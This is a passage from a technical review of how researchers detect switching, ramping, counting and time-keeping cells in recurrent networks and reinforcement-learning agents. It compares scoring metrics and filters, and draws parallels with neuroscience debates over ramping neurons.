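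Strobelt and colleagues found that networks with more than 500 cells were hard to analyse as a whole, even in their compact display. *Understanding Hidden Memories of Recurrent Neural Networks* makes the same criticism. It proposes a tool that computes each unit's average change in response to each word, then groups units and words that go together. This scales better, but it could overlook a cell that simply switches on and off. If a text opens and closes quotations with the same character, a quotation cell's average change at that character is close to zero, because the cell switches on at the start of a quotation and off at the end.

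Strobelt and colleagues also tried pruning cells automatically but decided against it because the results became harder to interpret when users no longer worked directly with the data. Size is not a problem for a filter that uses labels, because nobody needs to look at the lines. However, the filter can find cells only for behaviours that someone has labelled.

### Switching cells in agents

*Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022) comes closest to using a step filter on an agent. It studies agents that learn a task by following an expert in a simulated world. Each agent has a belief state, an internal summary of its situation. The researchers looked for units in the belief state whose activity varied over an episode. They found one, which they call a goal neuron, that turned on when the agent entered a goal sphere and stayed on while the agent remained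 inside.

They also checked whether the unit was responding to reward. It came on whether or not the agent received a reward in the sphere, so "inside a goal" describes it better than "being rewarded". You can make the same comparison with a step filter by scoring the cell against both labels, but the scores can differ only if the recording includes visits to a goal without a reward.

The researchers found other units by training a model to predict from the belief state whether the expert was present. The units with the largest weights in that model had clearly different values with and without the expert. Some rose when the expert appeared and others fell, so a search only for units that rise would have missed the ones that fell.

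Opposite responses can also occur within one cell. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning under Mixed Observability*, the walking robot's cells behave differently in the viewing region depending on which side the goal is on. Suppose a cell goes to 0.8 there when the goal is on the left and to −0.8 when it is on the right. If both cases are equally common, the cell's mean inside the region is zero, and the difference of means for the label "inside the region" would probably be small. Using a separate label for each goal side would reveal the cell.

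Thresholding also discards the shape of a unit's activity over time. The agents in *Adaptive patch foraging in deep reinforcement learning agents* have units whose activity rises from when the agent enters a patch until it leaves. A step filter would detect only when such a unit crossed the threshold, whereas a gradient filter measures the slope.

### Scores that mislead, especially for rare behaviours

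A cell can easily score well on precision or recall alone. A cell that comes on for a single step during a long behaviour has a precision of 1, and a cell that is always on has a recall of 1. Most other scores fail in less obvious ways. Oikarinen and colleagues looked for these failures by running two tests on 18 scores. In one, they randomly removed half of the positive entries from a unit's best label. In the other, they added random positive entries until the label had twice as many. Both changes make the label worse, so a usable score should fall. To pass, it had to fall by more than 0.001 for over 90 per cent of units.

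The table gives the share of units for which each score fell. Oikarinen and colleagues treat the label as a prediction of the unit's activity, so they swap the names "precision" and "recall". The table uses the definitions given earlier.

| Score | Fell when half the label was missing | Fell when the label was doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap / union | 93.6% | 99.8% |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% |
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% |
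| Precision | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| Recall | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| Difference of means | 59.8% | 99.3% |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% |

Accuracy, the share of steps at which the cell and label agree, does badly on both tests. Doubling the label never lowered precision, because extra positive entries can only add to the overlap between cell and label.

The worst failures involve rare behaviours. Suppose a drone spends 10 steps turning left and 10 turning right in a flight of 10,000 steps, and a cell is on during every turn in either direction. Scored against the label "turning left", the cell has a difference of means of 0.999. Its accuracy is also 0.999, the same as that of a cell that never comes on. Both scores are high because the 10 wrong steps are few compared with the 9,980 steps when the cell is correctly off. Overlap divided by union is only 0.5, because the label covers half of the steps when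 the cell is on. If turns took up half of the flight, still split equally between left and right, the difference of means would drop to 0.67, which would give a hint of the problem.

Another drawback of the difference of means is that it grows with the cell's scale. Multiplying a trace by ten multiplies the score by ten, although the cell follows the behaviour no better. Correlation corrects for this. For an on/off label, it equals the difference of means divided by the cell's standard deviation, times √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of steps inside the behaviour. It needs no threshold. Correlation is 0.89 for the worked example and 0.71 for the turning cell, so it also reflects the mismatch.

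In another experiment, Oikarinen and colleagues took units whose correct description they already knew and measured how reliably each score ranked that description above wrong ones. Correlation did best, with 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Overlap divided by union and F1 both got 0.81, and the difference of means got 0.70. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that scores without a threshold do better because turning values into on and off discards information. Most of these units were in a network's final layer, so the exact ranking may not hold for memory cells. The weakness with rare labels should still apply, because it follows from the formulas and doesn't depend on the kind of network.

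Judging cells by their strongest responses has the same problem. An LSTMVis user who reads the 50 best matches and finds only noun phrases learns something about precision, but not how many noun phrases the cells missed.

All of these scores count steps rather than occurrences. Suppose a behaviour occurs ten times, once for 910 steps and nine times for 10 steps each. A cell that comes on only for the long occurrence gets a recall and an overlap score of 0.91, although it misses nine of the ten occurrences. Counting the occurrences the cell detects, alongside the main score, would reveal these misses.

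A cell can also score well on one label because it follows another. Knauer and Rodner (2026, *In Search of Grandmother Cells*) addressed this when they searched every pair of neuron and concept in TabPFN, a model for tabular data. They had the model make four kinds of prediction from emergency patients' records, and used diagnostic codes as the concepts. For each concept, they ranked the neurons by mutual information, a measure of association that needs no on/off threshold. A neuron's "surprisal" for a concept is high if few other neurons score as well on it. Its "selectivity" for that concept is the concept's share of the neuron's total surprisal over all concepts.

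The two measures can disagree sharply. For one of the predictions, the neuron that Knauer and Rodner picked had the highest possible surprisal, 7.74, but a selectivity of only 0.30. Surprisal depends only on rank, so the best neuron for a concept gets 7.74 even if its association with the concept is weak. Neither that neuron's result nor that of the best pair for one of the other three predictions was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. No neuron's selectivity was above 0.73.

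The same check would be useful for an agent's cells, because a cell that passes a step filter for "turning left" may score just as well for "near a wall". Scoring the cell against every available label would reveal this. Selectivity still depends on which labels are available, and Knauer and Rodner note that it tends to be higher when there are fewer labels.

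## How does a gradient filter pick cells that rise or fall over an interval?

In a gradient filter, "gradient" means the slope of a cell trace, or how much the cell's value changes per step. In training, the word means a derivative that backpropagation computes. The output gradient is the derivative of the network's output with respect to one cell, so it measures how strongly the output would respond to a small change in that cell's value.

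A cell can have a steep slope but an output gradient of zero, as when a counter cell counts while its output gate is closed. A flag that stays at 1 has a slope of zero, but the network's next action may depend heavily on that flag.

### Fitting a line to a cell trace

The filter works on a chosen interval, such as the wait between a signal and a response. Within that interval, the researcher fits a straight line to each cell's trace by least squares and computes two numbers:

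```
slope         b = Σ(t − t̄)(cₜ − c̄) / Σ(t − t̄)²
correlation   r = Σ(t − t̄)(cₜ − c̄) / √( Σ(t − t̄)² · Σ(cₜ − c̄)² )
```

Here t̄ is the average of the step numbers and c̄ is the cell's average value. The correlation runs from −1 to 1 and reaches either end only if the trace is perfectly straight. The filter keeps a cell if the absolute values of both numbers reach their cut-offs.

Suppose a cell's trace is 0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8. Its average is 0.44, the numerator of both formulas is 1.70, and Σ(t − t̄)² is 10, so the slope is 0.17 per step. Σ(cₜ − c̄)² is 0.292, so the correlation is 1.70/√2.92, or 0.99.

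A simpler rule would subtract the starting value from the final value. The table compares the three measures on four traces.

| Trace | End minus start | Slope per step | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.17 | 0.99 |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.14 | 0.71 |
| 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.87 |
| 0.50, 0.51, 0.52, 0.53, 0.54 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 1.00 |

The simple rule cannot separate the steady rise in the first row from the late jump in the second. The slope uses every value, but it ranks the clean step in the third row above the steady rise. The correlation ranks the steady rise above the step, but it gives a perfect score to the last trace, which barely moves. The filter therefore needs cut-offs on both slope and correlation.

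The clean step passes a correlation cut-off of 0.8 and fails one of 0.9. If a cell jumps after k steps of an n-step interval, its correlation r is given by r² = 3k(n − k)/(n² − 1). For intervals of three or more steps, r is at most 0.89, reached by a jump in the middle of four steps, and for long intervals the maximum approaches about 0.87. A cut-off of 0.9 therefore rejects every clean step, while 0.8 accepts those that jump in roughly the middle 40 per cent of a long interval. But the higher cut-off also rejects ramps so noisy that the line accounts for less than 81 per cent of the trace's variance.

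Slopes have the same scale problem as the difference of means in a step filter. One remedy is to divide each trace by the cell's standard deviation over the whole recording. The researcher also needs a consistency rule, such as requiring a cell to pass both cut-offs, with the same sign, in at least 80 per cent of episodes.

Neuroscientists have applied similar rules to neurons. Donnelly, Paulsen and colleagues (2015), in *Ramping single unit activity in the medial prefrontal cortex and ventral striatum*, recorded neurons in rats that had to wait five seconds for a light before poking their nose into a hole. They averaged each neuron's firing rate, in standard deviations from its mean, over correct trials. They then fitted a line to the last three seconds before the poke and, as here, called its slope the gradient. A neuron counted as ramping if its slope exceeded 0.3 and its correlation exceeded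 0.5, both in absolute value, and its p-value was below 0.05 divided by the number of cells. This rule selected 49.5 per cent of 897 neurons in the medial prefrontal cortex and 50.4 per cent of 383 in the ventral striatum.

A correlation cut-off of 0.5 is lenient. By the formula above, a clean step reaches it unless the jump falls in the first or last 9 per cent of the interval, so some of these neurons may have switched abruptly rather than ramped. The count also depends on whether a neuron's whole pattern must be a ramp or only part of it. *Distributed coding of duration in rodent prefrontal cortex during time reproduction* describes each neuron's activity as a mixture of a few common shapes. About 10 per cent of the neurons showed a pure ramp, but 35 per cent had a ramping component.

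### Steps that average to a ramp

Donnelly and colleagues fitted their lines to averages over many trials, which is common practice because single neurons are noisy. But an average can ramp even if no single trial does. Suppose a memory cell switches from 0 to 1 in each of four episodes, one step later each time:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Correlation with time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Episode A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.71 |
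| Episode B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.87 |
| Episode C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.87 |
| Episode D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.71 |
| Average | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.00 |

A filter that runs on the average keeps this cell as a perfect ramp, but one that runs on each episode with a cut-off of 0.9 rejects it in all four. The difference matters because the network could read the elapsed time from a ramp at any step, whereas this cell's value shows only whether the switch has happened yet.

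Averaging can also hide a ramp. If a cell rises in some episodes and falls in others, the changes can cancel, as opposite responses do in a step filter's difference of means.

One safeguard is to fit the line separately in every episode and report how many episodes pass. Two checks help in doubtful cases. The first is the largest change between neighbouring steps divided by the total change over the interval, which is 0.29 for the steady rise worked out above and 1 for a clean step. The second is the cell's value halfway through the interval in each episode. These values are 1, 1, 0 and 0 in the four episodes, while a cell that ramped in the same way every time would have values close to 0.5.

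One can also align the episodes at each one's largest jump and average again. Steps then produce a sharp edge between two flat stretches, while ramps slope on both sides of the jump. Even noisy ramps will show some edge, because aligning them at their largest jumps creates one.

Averaging over cells carries the same risk as averaging over episodes. *Cortical circuit-based lossless neural integrator for perceptual decision-making*, which presents a simulated brain circuit, notes in its discussion of earlier recordings that individual neurons may step while population activity still ramps. A smooth average over a whole LSTM layer therefore doesn't show that any of its cells ramps.

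### The dispute over decision neurons

In neuroscience, this problem led to a long argument about the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), a part of the monkey brain. When a monkey judges which way a cloud of dots is moving, the average firing rate of many LIP neurons gradually rises or falls before the monkey answers. Many researchers took this as a sign that the neurons accumulate evidence until there is enough for a decision.

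Latimer, Yates and colleagues (2015), in *Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex reveal discrete steps during decision-making*, tested this on 40 LIP neurons whose average firing rates ramped. They fitted two models to the individual trials. The firing rate drifts noisily up or down in the first model and jumps once, at a random moment, to a high or low level in the second. The jumping model fitted 31 of the 40 neurons better.

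Both models reproduced the average firing rates fairly well. The jumping model explained 94 per cent of their variation and the drifting model explained 78 per cent. The models differed more on how much the responses varied from trial to trial, where the jumping model explained 40 per cent of the variation and the drifting model did worse than a constant would have. Latimer and colleagues also aligned the trials at the estimated jumps and found flat firing rates before and after them, but they acknowledged that this alone did not rule out ramping.

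Shadlen, Kiani and colleagues (2016), in *Comment on "Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex reveal discrete steps"*, objected to the claim that the neurons step. If the neurons jumped when the monkey reached its decision, lining trials up at the end of the decision should reveal the jump. In experiments where monkeys answered as soon as they were ready, the averages still ramped, and on slow trials the neurons did not stay at a neutral level until the end.

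Shadlen and colleagues argued against the possibility that different neurons jump at different times during the decision. They cited experiments in which monkeys saw a sequence of shapes, each of which counted for or against an answer. The firing rate changed by a graded amount with each shape. If each neuron jumped only once, later shapes should have had less effect, because more neurons would already have jumped, but the effect did not shrink.

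They also thought the model comparison was unfair because the jumping model could place its change anywhere in the trial, while the drifting model had to start at a fixed time. The monkey probably used only 70 to 300 milliseconds of evidence in trials that lasted 500 to 1,000 milliseconds, so a short ramp that began at a different time in each trial could look like a jump. Latimer, Yates and colleagues replied in *Response to Comment on "Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex"* that the objections concerned extrapolations they had not made.

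Better recordings have since favoured gradual change, though not a smooth ramp. In *Direct observation of the neural computations underlying a single decision*, Steinemann, Stine and colleagues (2024) recorded from up to 203 LIP neurons at once and combined their activity into one signal per trial. Each signal wandered up and down, and the signals from different trials spread apart over time much as a noisy accumulation of evidence predicts. Because each signal combines many neurons, the result is stronger evidence about the population than about any one neuron. Similar averages can also hide different processes. *A neural mechanism for terminating decisions* compares LIP with the superior colliculus, which receives signals from LIP, and finds similar averages but different behaviour on single trials.

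Much of this difficulty arises because neurons emit brief spikes, from which researchers have to estimate the underlying firing rate. An LSTM's cell values are available exactly at every step of every episode, so researchers can look at individual traces to see whether a memory cell steps or ramps.

### A published procedure from start to finish

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *State Space Models Naturally Produce Traveling Waves, Time Cells*, used a complete set of rules to sort the units of a trained network. Their network is a state-space model, a recurrent architecture without the LSTM's gates. An agent built on it sees three stimuli, with a delay after each of the first two, and has to say which lasted longest. After training, the researchers froze the weights, ran 1,000 episodes, and averaged each unit's activity at every step of the delay. They then classified the units as follows:

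| Test | Criterion |
|---|---|
| Ramping cell | Line fit with p at most 0.05 and a correlation of at least 0.9 |
| Time cell | Temporal information above the 99th percentile of 100 shuffled curves |
| Reliability (for both) | Correlation between the averages of odd and even episodes above the 99th percentile of 100 shuffled comparisons |

The gradient filter selects falling units as well as rising ones, so its correlation cut-off presumably ignores the sign. The p-value test excludes no further units, because with a 30-step delay a correlation of about 0.36 is already enough for p = 0.05, and the filter requires 0.9. The usual p-value also assumes that deviations from the line are independent from step to step, which is a poor assumption for a unit that carries its value forward. The filter has no cut-off on the slope, so a unit whose value barely changes can qualify if it changes in a straight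 line.

Temporal information measures how unevenly a unit's activity is spread over the interval. Lin, Huang and Richards (2023), in *Temporal encoding in deep reinforcement learning agents*, had earlier used the same criteria on the hidden states of LSTMs, and they write it as:

```
temporal information = Σ p(t) · λ(t) · log₂( λ(t) / λ̄ )
```

Here λ(t) is the unit's average activity at step t, λ̄ is its average over the whole interval, and p(t) is the share of time spent at step t. For five steps, a flat curve scores 0 and the single peak 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 scores 0.46. But the ramp 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 also scores 0.24. Both teams therefore subtract the fitted line from a ramping unit's curve before computing the score, so that only a peak on top of the ramp counts. As described, this subtraction leaves a curve with an average of zero, for which the formula is undefined. Lin and colleagues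 do not explain how they avoided this problem.

To make a shuffled curve, Lin and colleagues shifted each episode's activity by a random number of steps, wrapping values from the end around to the start, and then averaged over episodes. Because they averaged 5,000 episodes, the shuffled curve is nearly flat. Almost any unit whose average activity changes during the interval will exceed it, even without a clear peak. This probably explains why almost every unit in their untrained networks qualified as a time cell, while none qualified as a ramping cell. Lin and colleagues caution that such cells are tuned to time partly because researchers define them by how their activity changes over time.

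The reliability test doesn't catch the averaging error either. If a cell steps at a random moment in each episode, the averages over the 500 odd-numbered and 500 even-numbered episodes will both be smooth ramps and will agree almost perfectly. This is unlikely to matter in the state-space model. The network receives no input during the delay, and each unit's state is multiplied by the same fixed number at every step, so it can't jump at a random moment. An LSTM's gates can open or close suddenly, so applying the procedure to an LSTM also requires checking individual episodes.

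In the current version of their paper, Lu and colleagues report that 61.8 per cent of units qualified as ramping cells and 21.0 per cent as time cells. In a network of 50 units, that is about 31 ramping cells and 10 or 11 time cells. A unit can belong to both classes, so the two shares can't be added.

Ramping cells and time cells come from the same mechanism. The fixed number that multiplies each unit is complex, so one can picture the unit's state as an arrow that turns by a constant angle at every step. The recorded value is how far the arrow points to the right. If an arrow starts pointing right and makes half a turn during the delay, its value falls from 1 to −1. The fall is slightly S-shaped, but its correlation with time is −0.99, so the unit counts as a ramping cell. If another arrow turns at the same speed but starts pointing straight down, its value rises from 0 to 1 and returns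 to 0, like that of a time cell. Lu and colleagues conclude that the two are the same kind of unit observed in different ways.

The label also depends on the length of the interval. An arrow that turns by 6 degrees per step makes half a turn in 30 steps but one and two-thirds turns in 100 steps, which would look like an oscillation. When the researchers retrained the network on 100-step delays, the units learned to turn more slowly.

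Most of this structure was present before training. Lu and colleagues normally start the network with a chosen range of turning speeds. At least one active unit peaked at an average of 13.7 of the delay's 30 steps before training and 13.5 after it. After training, networks whose units could decay but not turn had peaks at only 2.5 steps. Yet they answered correctly 86.8 per cent of the time, compared with 88.1 per cent for the standard network, so the task does not require a sequence of time cells.

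The researchers also removed units from trained networks. Accuracy stayed high after they removed about 20 of the fastest-turning units, but dropped immediately when they started with the slowest, which include the ramping and time cells. Removing any single unit made no significant difference. The two units whose removal hurt most were not part of the time cell sequence.

### Shapes that a slope rule misses

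A line fit rejects many traces that depend strongly on time. A brief peak in the middle of the interval, such as 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, has a slope of zero, and so does a full cycle of an oscillation that starts and ends at its highest point. Temporal information can detect the peak. For oscillations, the July 2025 version of Lu and colleagues' paper had a separate class for units with two or more distinct peaks, but the current version drops that class.

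A cell that decays along a curve can pass or fail the filter depending on the length of the interval. The leaky memory with a forget gate of 0.99 shrinks by a factor of e about every 100 steps, which is its time constant. Over a 100-step interval its trace is nearly straight, with a correlation of −0.99. The correlation is −0.86 over 500 steps and −0.69 over 1,000. With a cut-off of 0.9, the filter rejects such a cell once the interval is longer than about four times its time constant.

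*Hierarchical temporal receptive windows and zero-shot timescale generalization* describes this kind of decay in the brain, where "temporal context cells" decay exponentially at many different rates. Kabir, Mochizuki-Freeman and Tiganj (2025), in *Deep reinforcement learning with time-scale invariant memory*, built an artificial memory on the same principle, with one layer of units that decay exponentially and another whose units peak one after another. They group ramping and decaying neurons together as those whose firing rate rises or falls monotonically, so the change need not follow a straight line.

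A rank correlation comes closer to that definition. It replaces each value with its rank, so any trace that only rises or only falls scores 1 or −1, however curved it is. But the trace 0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.99, 1 also scores 1, although it is practically a step. Fitting an exponential curve to the trace avoids this and also estimates the decay rate.

A gradient filter can miss a perfectly straight ramp if the interval is badly placed. Heldman, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Time or distance encoding by hippocampal neurons via heterogeneous ramping rates*, found neurons in mice that became active together when the animal began to move, then ramped down at different rates. A memory cell that jumps and then ramps down in this way might have the trace 0, 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25. Its slope over all five steps is zero because the jump at the start cancels the fall. If the interval begins one step later,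 the slope is −0.25 and the correlation is −1.

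## How do trained networks keep time, and in which cells?

A cell that passes a gradient filter may track anything that changes steadily during the interval. RSDNet's cell 410, for example, might track either elapsed time or the progress of the operation. Researchers can more easily check whether a cell tracks time when they set the interval's length themselves and reward the network for timing it correctly.

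### One clock in the memory and another on the screen

In *Interval timing in deep reinforcement learning agents* (2019), Deverett, Faulkner and colleagues gave such a task to an agent that watches a simulated screen and chooses where to look. In each trial, a red "Ready" cue flashes, followed 10 to 100 frames later (0.17 to 1.67 seconds at 60 frames per second) by a yellow "Set" cue. The agent then has to wait the same amount of time before it looks at a target marked "Go".

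An agent with 128 LSTM cells learned to reproduce the delays almost perfectly. It could also reproduce delays that were absent from training, so it had learned a general rule rather than just memorizing the ten training durations.

To see how the agent keeps time, Deverett and colleagues summarised all 128 cells by their first principal component, the weighted sum of the cells that captures the most variation. This sum rises from Ready to Set, then falls back to its starting value over the same length of time. It peaks higher after a long delay than after a short one. The agent could therefore time its response by looking at the target when the sum returns to its starting value.

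This is good evidence for a counter in the layer as a whole but, like any sum or average over cells, it doesn't show that a single cell ramps. A gradient filter could show whether one does if it treated the time before and after Set as separate intervals, so that the rise and the fall don't cancel.

While the agent measures the delay, it keeps its gaze near the centre of the screen. In the second half of the trial, after Set, it moves its gaze steadily towards the target and arrives when the time is up. A cell that merely followed the position of the gaze would therefore also change steadily during this half.

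Gaze position can even replace memory. Deverett and colleagues trained a second agent with an ordinary feedforward network in place of the LSTM, so it could respond only to the current image. It still learned the task, though more slowly and less accurately than the first agent. After Ready, its gaze followed a fixed path across the screen, and when Set appeared, it switched to another path that led to the target. Because these paths varied little, gaze position indicated how much time had passed. The network's hidden units also varied with the delay, although it had no memory. A search for time-tracking units could therefore find some even in an agent that keeps time only through its gaze.

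In another variant, the LSTM's weights were random and stayed fixed while the rest of the agent trained as usual. This agent learned as well as the one with a trained LSTM, probably because the state of a random recurrent network keeps changing after a cue. Different moments then produce different patterns across the cells, and later layers can learn to recognise the pattern for the right moment. The agent may also have used the gaze trick, which can't be ruled out because Deverett and colleagues report its accuracy but not its eye movements. Either way, an agent can learn to time an interval without training any of its memory cells to count.

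Kabir and colleagues also froze an LSTM, and their agent failed a timing task with realistic 3D images. Their trained LSTM failed the same task, so we can conclude little from this about whether random weights are enough.

### Two counter cells in a recall task

The clearest examples of single cells that count come from a task with words. In *LSTMs Exploit Linguistic Attributes of Data*, Liu, Levy and colleagues (2018) trained LSTMs to read a fixed number of words and then name the middle one. The network can solve this by counting to the middle word, storing it and ignoring the rest.

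Liu and colleagues examined a 100-cell network that did this perfectly for sequences of 300 words. They fitted a linear probe, a linear model that takes many cells as input, to predict how many words the network had read. The probe reached an R² (the share of variation it accounts for) of 0.998 using the whole cell state. The best single cells were number 77, with an R² of 0.919, and number 61, with 0.901. In the example they plot, the values of both cells rise in a straight line until the target word and then drop almost to zero.

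The two single-cell figures probably cover only the first half of the sequence. A trace that rises steadily for the first half of a sequence and stays at zero for the second has a correlation of −0.45 with the step number, and so an R² of only 0.2. A gradient filter would therefore reject both cells if applied to all 300 words, but keep them if applied to the first 150.

Over 150 steps, an R² of 0.919 corresponds to a typical error of about 12 steps, compared with about 2 for the whole cell state. If the error comes from noise, the network could not use cell 77 alone to determine exactly when to store a word. If it comes from a slight curve in the trace, cell 77 could still give the exact time, because the network could learn which value corresponds to the middle word. The R² doesn't distinguish between these cases, but plotting the cell's value at the middle word over many sequences would.

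The frozen LSTM could apparently count without learning to, but here counting depended on the training data. An LSTM with 50 cells trained on newspaper text could recall the middle of sequences up to 160 words long. The same network trained on words drawn uniformly at random failed beyond length 10. The test for both used only rare words in random order. Liu and colleagues suspect that ordinary text gives the network approximate ways to reduce its error before it has learned to count.

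The design may also have encouraged clear counters. Liu and colleagues trained only the LSTM and froze the layers before and after it, the reverse of the frozen-LSTM experiment, so no other part of the network could learn to extract the time from a messy state.

### Time cells in tasks that do not need them

Lin and colleagues compared a task that requires timing with one that requires memory but not timing, training 50 agents on each. In the timing task, the agent sees two stimuli, each lasting 10 to 40 steps, and has to say which lasted longer. In the other task, it sees a stimulus on the left or right, waits 40 steps and then has to choose the opposite side.

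Using the criteria described earlier, they found similar numbers of time cells in both groups, but ramping cells were more common in the agents that compared durations. Their untrained networks had no ramping cells, so training evidently produced them, and training on a task that required timing seems to have produced more.

Lin and colleagues then removed the need for memory as well, by always rewarding the left side. Time cells and ramping cells still appeared, but the units carried less information about the stimulus side. When the agent had to remember the stimulus, most units had very different traces after left and right stimuli, and a decoder could recover the side throughout the delay. Without the need for memory, the traces were nearly identical, and the decoder's accuracy declined to chance before the delay ended.

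Lin and colleagues point to the value estimate, the agent's running prediction of future reward, to explain why an agent that doesn't need a clock would have ramping cells. Their agents discount the future by 1 per cent per step, so a reward 40 steps away is worth 0.67 of its full value, rising to 1 as the reward approaches. This rise is almost linear over the 40 steps, with a correlation with time above 0.99, so a cell that held only the value estimate would easily pass a gradient filter.

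One test of the idea used agents with two separate networks, one to estimate value and one to choose actions. Ramping cells appeared in the value network, while most units in the action network oscillated and almost none ramped. Many of these agents never learned the task, so the comparison covers only those that did. Other agents could be checked by making one stimulus lead to a larger reward than the other. A cell that tracks value should then reach different levels after the two stimuli, whereas a cell that tracks time should behave the same way after both.

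Lin and colleagues also found that a decoder trained on correct trials read the elapsed time just as accurately on trials where the agent answered wrongly. They conclude that the encoding of time is separate from the behaviour. But the agent also has to remember the first duration and compare it with the second, and it could fail at either while its cells still track time accurately.

When the agent could walk around during the delay, units that looked like time cells and ramping cells appeared again, but they carried significant information only about the agent's location, not about the time or the stimulus. If an agent walks much the same route on every trial, a cell that responds to one place on the route will be active at about the same moment each time, and so will look like a time cell. The memoryless agent's units varied with the delay for the same reason.

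### Ramps that run at different speeds

A clock should run at the same speed whatever the agent is about to do. The foraging agents in *Adaptive patch foraging in deep reinforcement learning agents* can be used to test this because they choose when an interval ends. While an agent is in a patch, the reward there shrinks by about 1 per cent per step, and the agent eventually has to leave for the other patch, which has refilled in the meantime. The agents stay for about 122 steps on average, but visits vary in length even when the distance between the patches is the same.

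The researchers sorted one agent's visits into four groups by leaving time and compared the slopes of its LSTM units' activity across the groups. In the unit they plot, activity rose faster on visits that ended sooner, a relationship that was significant for 19 consecutive steps. The traces then appear to converge shortly before the agent leaves. A counter would rise at the same rate on every visit and end higher after longer ones. This unit's activity looks more like a decision signal that builds up to a threshold, as researchers have proposed for neurons in foraging monkeys.

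Across distances, however, the unit behaved like a plain counter. When the patches were farther apart, the agent stayed longer and the unit's value rose further before the agent left, but its slope did not change significantly. A clock whose speed varies randomly from visit to visit, combined with a threshold that depends on the distance, could reconcile the results, though other explanations are possible. The paper cautions that the agents do not necessarily work by accumulating evidence. A principal component accounting for about 14 per cent of the layer's variation showed most of the same patterns, so those patterns are not unique to this unit.

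Kabir and colleagues changed the speed of the task instead. Their agents had to classify an interval as short or long. The six possible intervals ranged from 30 to 48 steps in the fastest version and from 300 to 480 in the slowest. On a simple version of the task without images, LSTM agents learned at every speed, but how quickly they learned depended on the speed. Agents with the artificial memory described earlier, which represents time on a logarithmic scale, learned about equally fast at every speed.

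The two kinds of memory represent time very differently, but both contained ramping cells and time cells, as did a simple recurrent network. Finding time cells in a network is therefore not enough to tell which kind of memory it has. In the artificial memory, a time cell that peaked twice as late had a peak about twice as wide, as in the brain. This proportion follows from the memory's design, since its weights come from a formula and not from training. The LSTM agent did not show the proportion, although Lin and colleagues did see broader peaks later in the delay in their own LSTMs.

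### Oscillations in one task and no visible timer in another

Some trained LSTMs seem to keep time by oscillating. In *Emergent time-keeping mechanisms in a deep reinforcement learning agent*, Pednekar, Garrido and colleagues (2025) trained an agent to watch a video one frame at a time and press a button on every fourth frame. Most of the LSTM's 256 hidden-state values peaked every four steps, and the units with the largest weights on the button press had especially large oscillations. In agents trained on intervals of two, three and five steps, the hidden-state values oscillated at matching rates.

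Once the agent had learned the task, the oscillation did not depend on the images. The agent earned the maximum reward of 5 on a blank video and 4.35 on random frames. But agents trained on blank or random videos from the start never learned the task, so the images must have helped the oscillation develop.

Pednekar and colleagues contrast these oscillations with the counters of Deverett and colleagues. The difference may be smaller than it seems, because a cell that counts 0, 1, 2, 3 and then resets also repeats every four steps, and a frequency analysis would show its strongest peak at the same frequency. Its correlation with time, which a gradient filter measures, would be 1 within each cycle but only 0.19 over the 20-step episode. Some of the rhythm also comes from the task, because the button's score is a weighted sum of the LSTM's outputs and must be high on every fourth step and low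 in between. Units with large weights on the button are therefore likely to follow that rhythm, whatever mechanism generates it.

The same group found no identifiable timer when timing was part of a larger task. In *Modulation of temporal decision-making in a deep reinforcement learning agent* (Pednekar, Khaluf and colleagues, 2025), an agent plays a simplified version of the cooking game *Overcooked*, in which it puts an onion in an oven, waits for the soup to cook and delivers it. Each agent trained with one cooking time, between 7 and 10 steps, and got no signal when the soup was ready. The first principal component of its LSTM followed a complicated oscillation that restarted with each soup. Some of the oscillation's frequencies had periods close to the cooking time, but the researchers could not link them to a clock. They suggest the agent may lack a dedicated timer because it has other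 things to do and gets no immediate reward for good timing.

These networks may still have a timer. The first principal component captures whatever varies most, which in this task may well be the agent's walking back and forth, so it could miss a counter in a few cells. Searching cell by cell, with each interval starting when the onion enters the oven, would be more sensitive.

An agent without an LSTM solved the same task by trying the oven repeatedly until the soup came out, which requires no sense of time. *Chronocooked* (Pednekar, Garrido-Pérez and colleagues, 2026) turned this behaviour into a benchmark for whether an agent keeps time. It records when the agent starts trying the oven without pause. For cooking times of 4 to 24 steps, LSTMs with 125 or 256 cells started later when the soup took longer, while a memoryless network started almost immediately.

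That leaves open whether the clock is in the LSTM or in the agent's movements, since pacing up and down a fixed number of times would also measure the wait. Pednekar and colleagues therefore count how many different sequences of actions an agent uses while it waits. They take the many sequences used by the larger LSTMs as a sign of an internal clock. But the count compares episodes with different starting positions, so an agent with a separate fixed routine for each position would also score high.

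### When most of the memory is a clock

In all of these timing tasks, the researchers were looking for a clock, but Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, found one while studying what appeared to be ordinary task memory. The agent searches a small walled grid for a red ball and can see only the squares in front of it. With a 32-cell LSTM, it found the ball on 84 per cent of test maps, compared with 59 per cent for a smaller network without memory. The obvious explanation is that the LSTM stores where the agent has been and what it has seen.

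But an LSTM can also count steps, and the step number is useful in this task because the episode ends after 32 steps and the reward for finding the ball falls from nearly 1 at the start to 0.1 at the end. Reveron-Fonseca therefore trained more networks for a longer time, gave some of them the step number as an extra input, and tested them all on new maps.

| Network | Receives the step number | Success |
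|---|---|---|
| LSTM | No | 95.0% |
| Memoryless, same size as the LSTM | Yes | 91.7% |
| LSTM with its state erased at every step | Yes | 91.5% |
| Memoryless, a quarter of the size | Yes | 90.7% |
| LSTM with its state erased at every step | No | 67.0% |
| Memoryless, same size as the LSTM | No | 65.1% |
| Memoryless, a quarter of the size | No | 61.9% |

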